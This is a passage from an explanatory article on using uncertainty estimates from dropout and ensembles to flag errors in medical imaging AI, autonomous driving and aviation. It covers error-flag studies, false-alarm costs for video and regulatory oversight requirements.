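A new study gives stronger evidence for a plain flag, although its reviewers were AI agents rather than humans. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, trained a vision transformer on 137,593 chest radiographs and ran 30 dropout passes for each image. Ranking the answers by how far a single pass lay from 0.5 gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.74 for detecting errors. Adding the spread across the passes raised it to 0.77. This is a small but clear gain over a single pass, but the comparison doesn't show whether the spread would improve on the average of the 30 passes.

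A language-model agent then decided whether to accept each finding or escalate it, for example to a radiologist. The agent caught 63% of the classifier's errors when it received the raw numbers, and 79% when a separate calculation turned those numbers into a yes-or-no flag. On the findings with above-median uncertainty, the flag reduced confident misdiagnoses from 8.5% to 2.7%. Part of this reduction came from the agent escalating more of those findings, 84% instead of 66%. A hospital with few radiologists might not be able to review that many.

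Radiologists may benefit from a similarly simple display. At a 2026 conference, Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School presented a test of AI that classified each mammogram as reliably positive, reliably negative or uncertain. For uncertain mammograms, it advised radiologists to rely on their own judgement. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that radiologists detected 95% of cancers with these categories, 73% with ordinary AI scores and 62% unaided, though the article's summary gives the first figure as 93%. Specificity did not differ significantly.

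The test set must have contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. Without AI, only 66% of the women whom the radiologists judged healthy really were, compared with more than 99% in a screening programme. Radiologists who expect many cancers may behave differently from those who see at most one per 100 examinations. Bahl called for larger studies in varied screening populations.

### When nobody can look in time

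A hospital can wait for a reviewer, but a moving vehicle has to act on every image. A car at 100 km/h would travel 3.5 metres during the 30 full passes that Denoodt and Hess timed at 0.125 seconds, and nearly 23 metres during their 200 passes. With a camera recording 30 frames a second, the 30 passes would last almost four frames. Mobiny and colleagues ran ten passes in under 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card by processing them as one batch, but an interval needs hundreds of draws per frame, which is realistic only if the last layer alone has random weights.

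Handing control to a person takes much longer. UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to bring itself to a safe stop. In ten seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels about 280 metres. A handover is therefore useful for thickening fog or a failing camera, but too slow for an object 50 metres ahead that the system cannot confidently identify.

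If a flagged object is nearby, the car needs an immediate fallback, such as easing off the accelerator, leaving a larger gap, or treating the object as the most vulnerable of the plausible classes. The fallback should depend as little as possible on the part that may have failed. If the camera's classifier is uncertain, the car can still use radar to measure distance and decide whether to brake, but a second program that uses the same camera may repeat the error.

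### The cost of a false alarm on the road

An unnecessary review wastes a few minutes of a doctor's time, but unnecessary hard braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. A false alarm rate that seems low for single images is far too high for video. At 30 frames a second, the digit screen's 3% rate would produce nearly one false alarm a second, and even a rate of 0.01% would produce about 11 an hour.

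Matching the response to the error chance reduces this danger. Suppose an unhandled error has a cost of 1,000. Easing off costs 1 and prevents 60% of the harm, while hard braking costs 50 and prevents 95%. If q is the chance of an error, easing off is worthwhile when

600q > 1, or q > 0.17%

and hard braking is better than easing off when

950q − 50 > 600q − 1, or q > 14%

The car should therefore slow gently for a wide range of doubtful frames and brake hard only when the danger is considerable. The loss values are invented, but the same calculation works with estimates from accident data. The controller can't choose between these two responses from the overlap rule's flag alone, so it also needs an estimate of the probability of error.

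A plane approaching a runway can usually climb away and try again, though this uses fuel and takes several minutes. It cannot stop in the air, and once it has landed there may not be enough runway left to take off again. A system that uses a camera to find the runway must therefore flag uncertain detections while the plane can still climb away. A warehouse robot has the simplest fallback because it can often stand still.

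### Errors that last for many frames

The screen has many chances to flag an object in a video, but they are not independent. Suppose the classifier mistakes a pedestrian in deep shadow for part of a wall, and the screen catches such errors in 20% of frames. If frames were independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all 30 frames of a one-second clip would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. But the shadow hardly changes in a second. If the screen catches each such pedestrian in either every frame or none, the probability stays at 80%.

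A controller can ignore isolated flags by acting only after three flagged frames in a row, which delays its response by a tenth of a second at 30 frames a second. If frames were independent and the false alarm rate were 3%, this would cut false alarms from 3,240 an hour to about three. But a wet road or low sun can cause false alarms for minutes, and waiting for three frames won't remove those.

If the system draws new weights for each frame, the flag may switch on and off for a borderline object even when the image hardly changes, which makes the frames look more independent than they are. If it uses the same set of draws throughout a drive, any change in the interval comes from a change in the image.

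A developer should therefore count errors by event instead of by frame. A pedestrian misclassified in 60 consecutive frames is one error, and the screen catches it only if the flag comes early enough for the car to respond. The false alarm rate should be the number of unnecessary interventions per hour or per 1,000 kilometres.

### Predicting failures in a simulator

Simulators let researchers count failures without endangering anyone. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Grewal, Tonella and Stocco tested whether disagreement among sampled networks could predict when a simulated car would leave the road. The networks chose steering angles instead of classes, so disagreement meant a spread of angles. Both dropout and ensembles gave warnings several seconds ahead, and ensembles detected most of the failures without false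 alarms. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier monitor that compared each camera image with the scenes it had learned to reconstruct and predicted 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead.

These results are encouraging because a few seconds are enough to slow down. But a short test without false alarms is weak evidence that they are rare. If a car drove for ten hours without one, the true rate could still be as high as about one every three hours, by the same calculation as for accepted images without an error. The simulated roads were also much simpler than a city street, and researchers created many of the failures by altering the weather or the network.

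### What regulators ask for

Medical approvals currently limit how an accepted answer can be used. ScreenPoint Medical states that its mammography software has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration and a European CE certificate as an aid to physicians reading the images. Neither approval covers ruling out cancer without a physician, which the workload reduction in the Córdoba trial depended on. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limits, override their outputs and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much.

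Aviation guidance addresses uncertainty more directly. In its second concept paper on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to design systems that can indicate confidence in an output, based on measurements or quantified uncertainty. This allows credible intervals but does not require them. UN Regulation No. 157 focuses on the fallback, including how the car warns the driver and how it stops if the driver does not respond.
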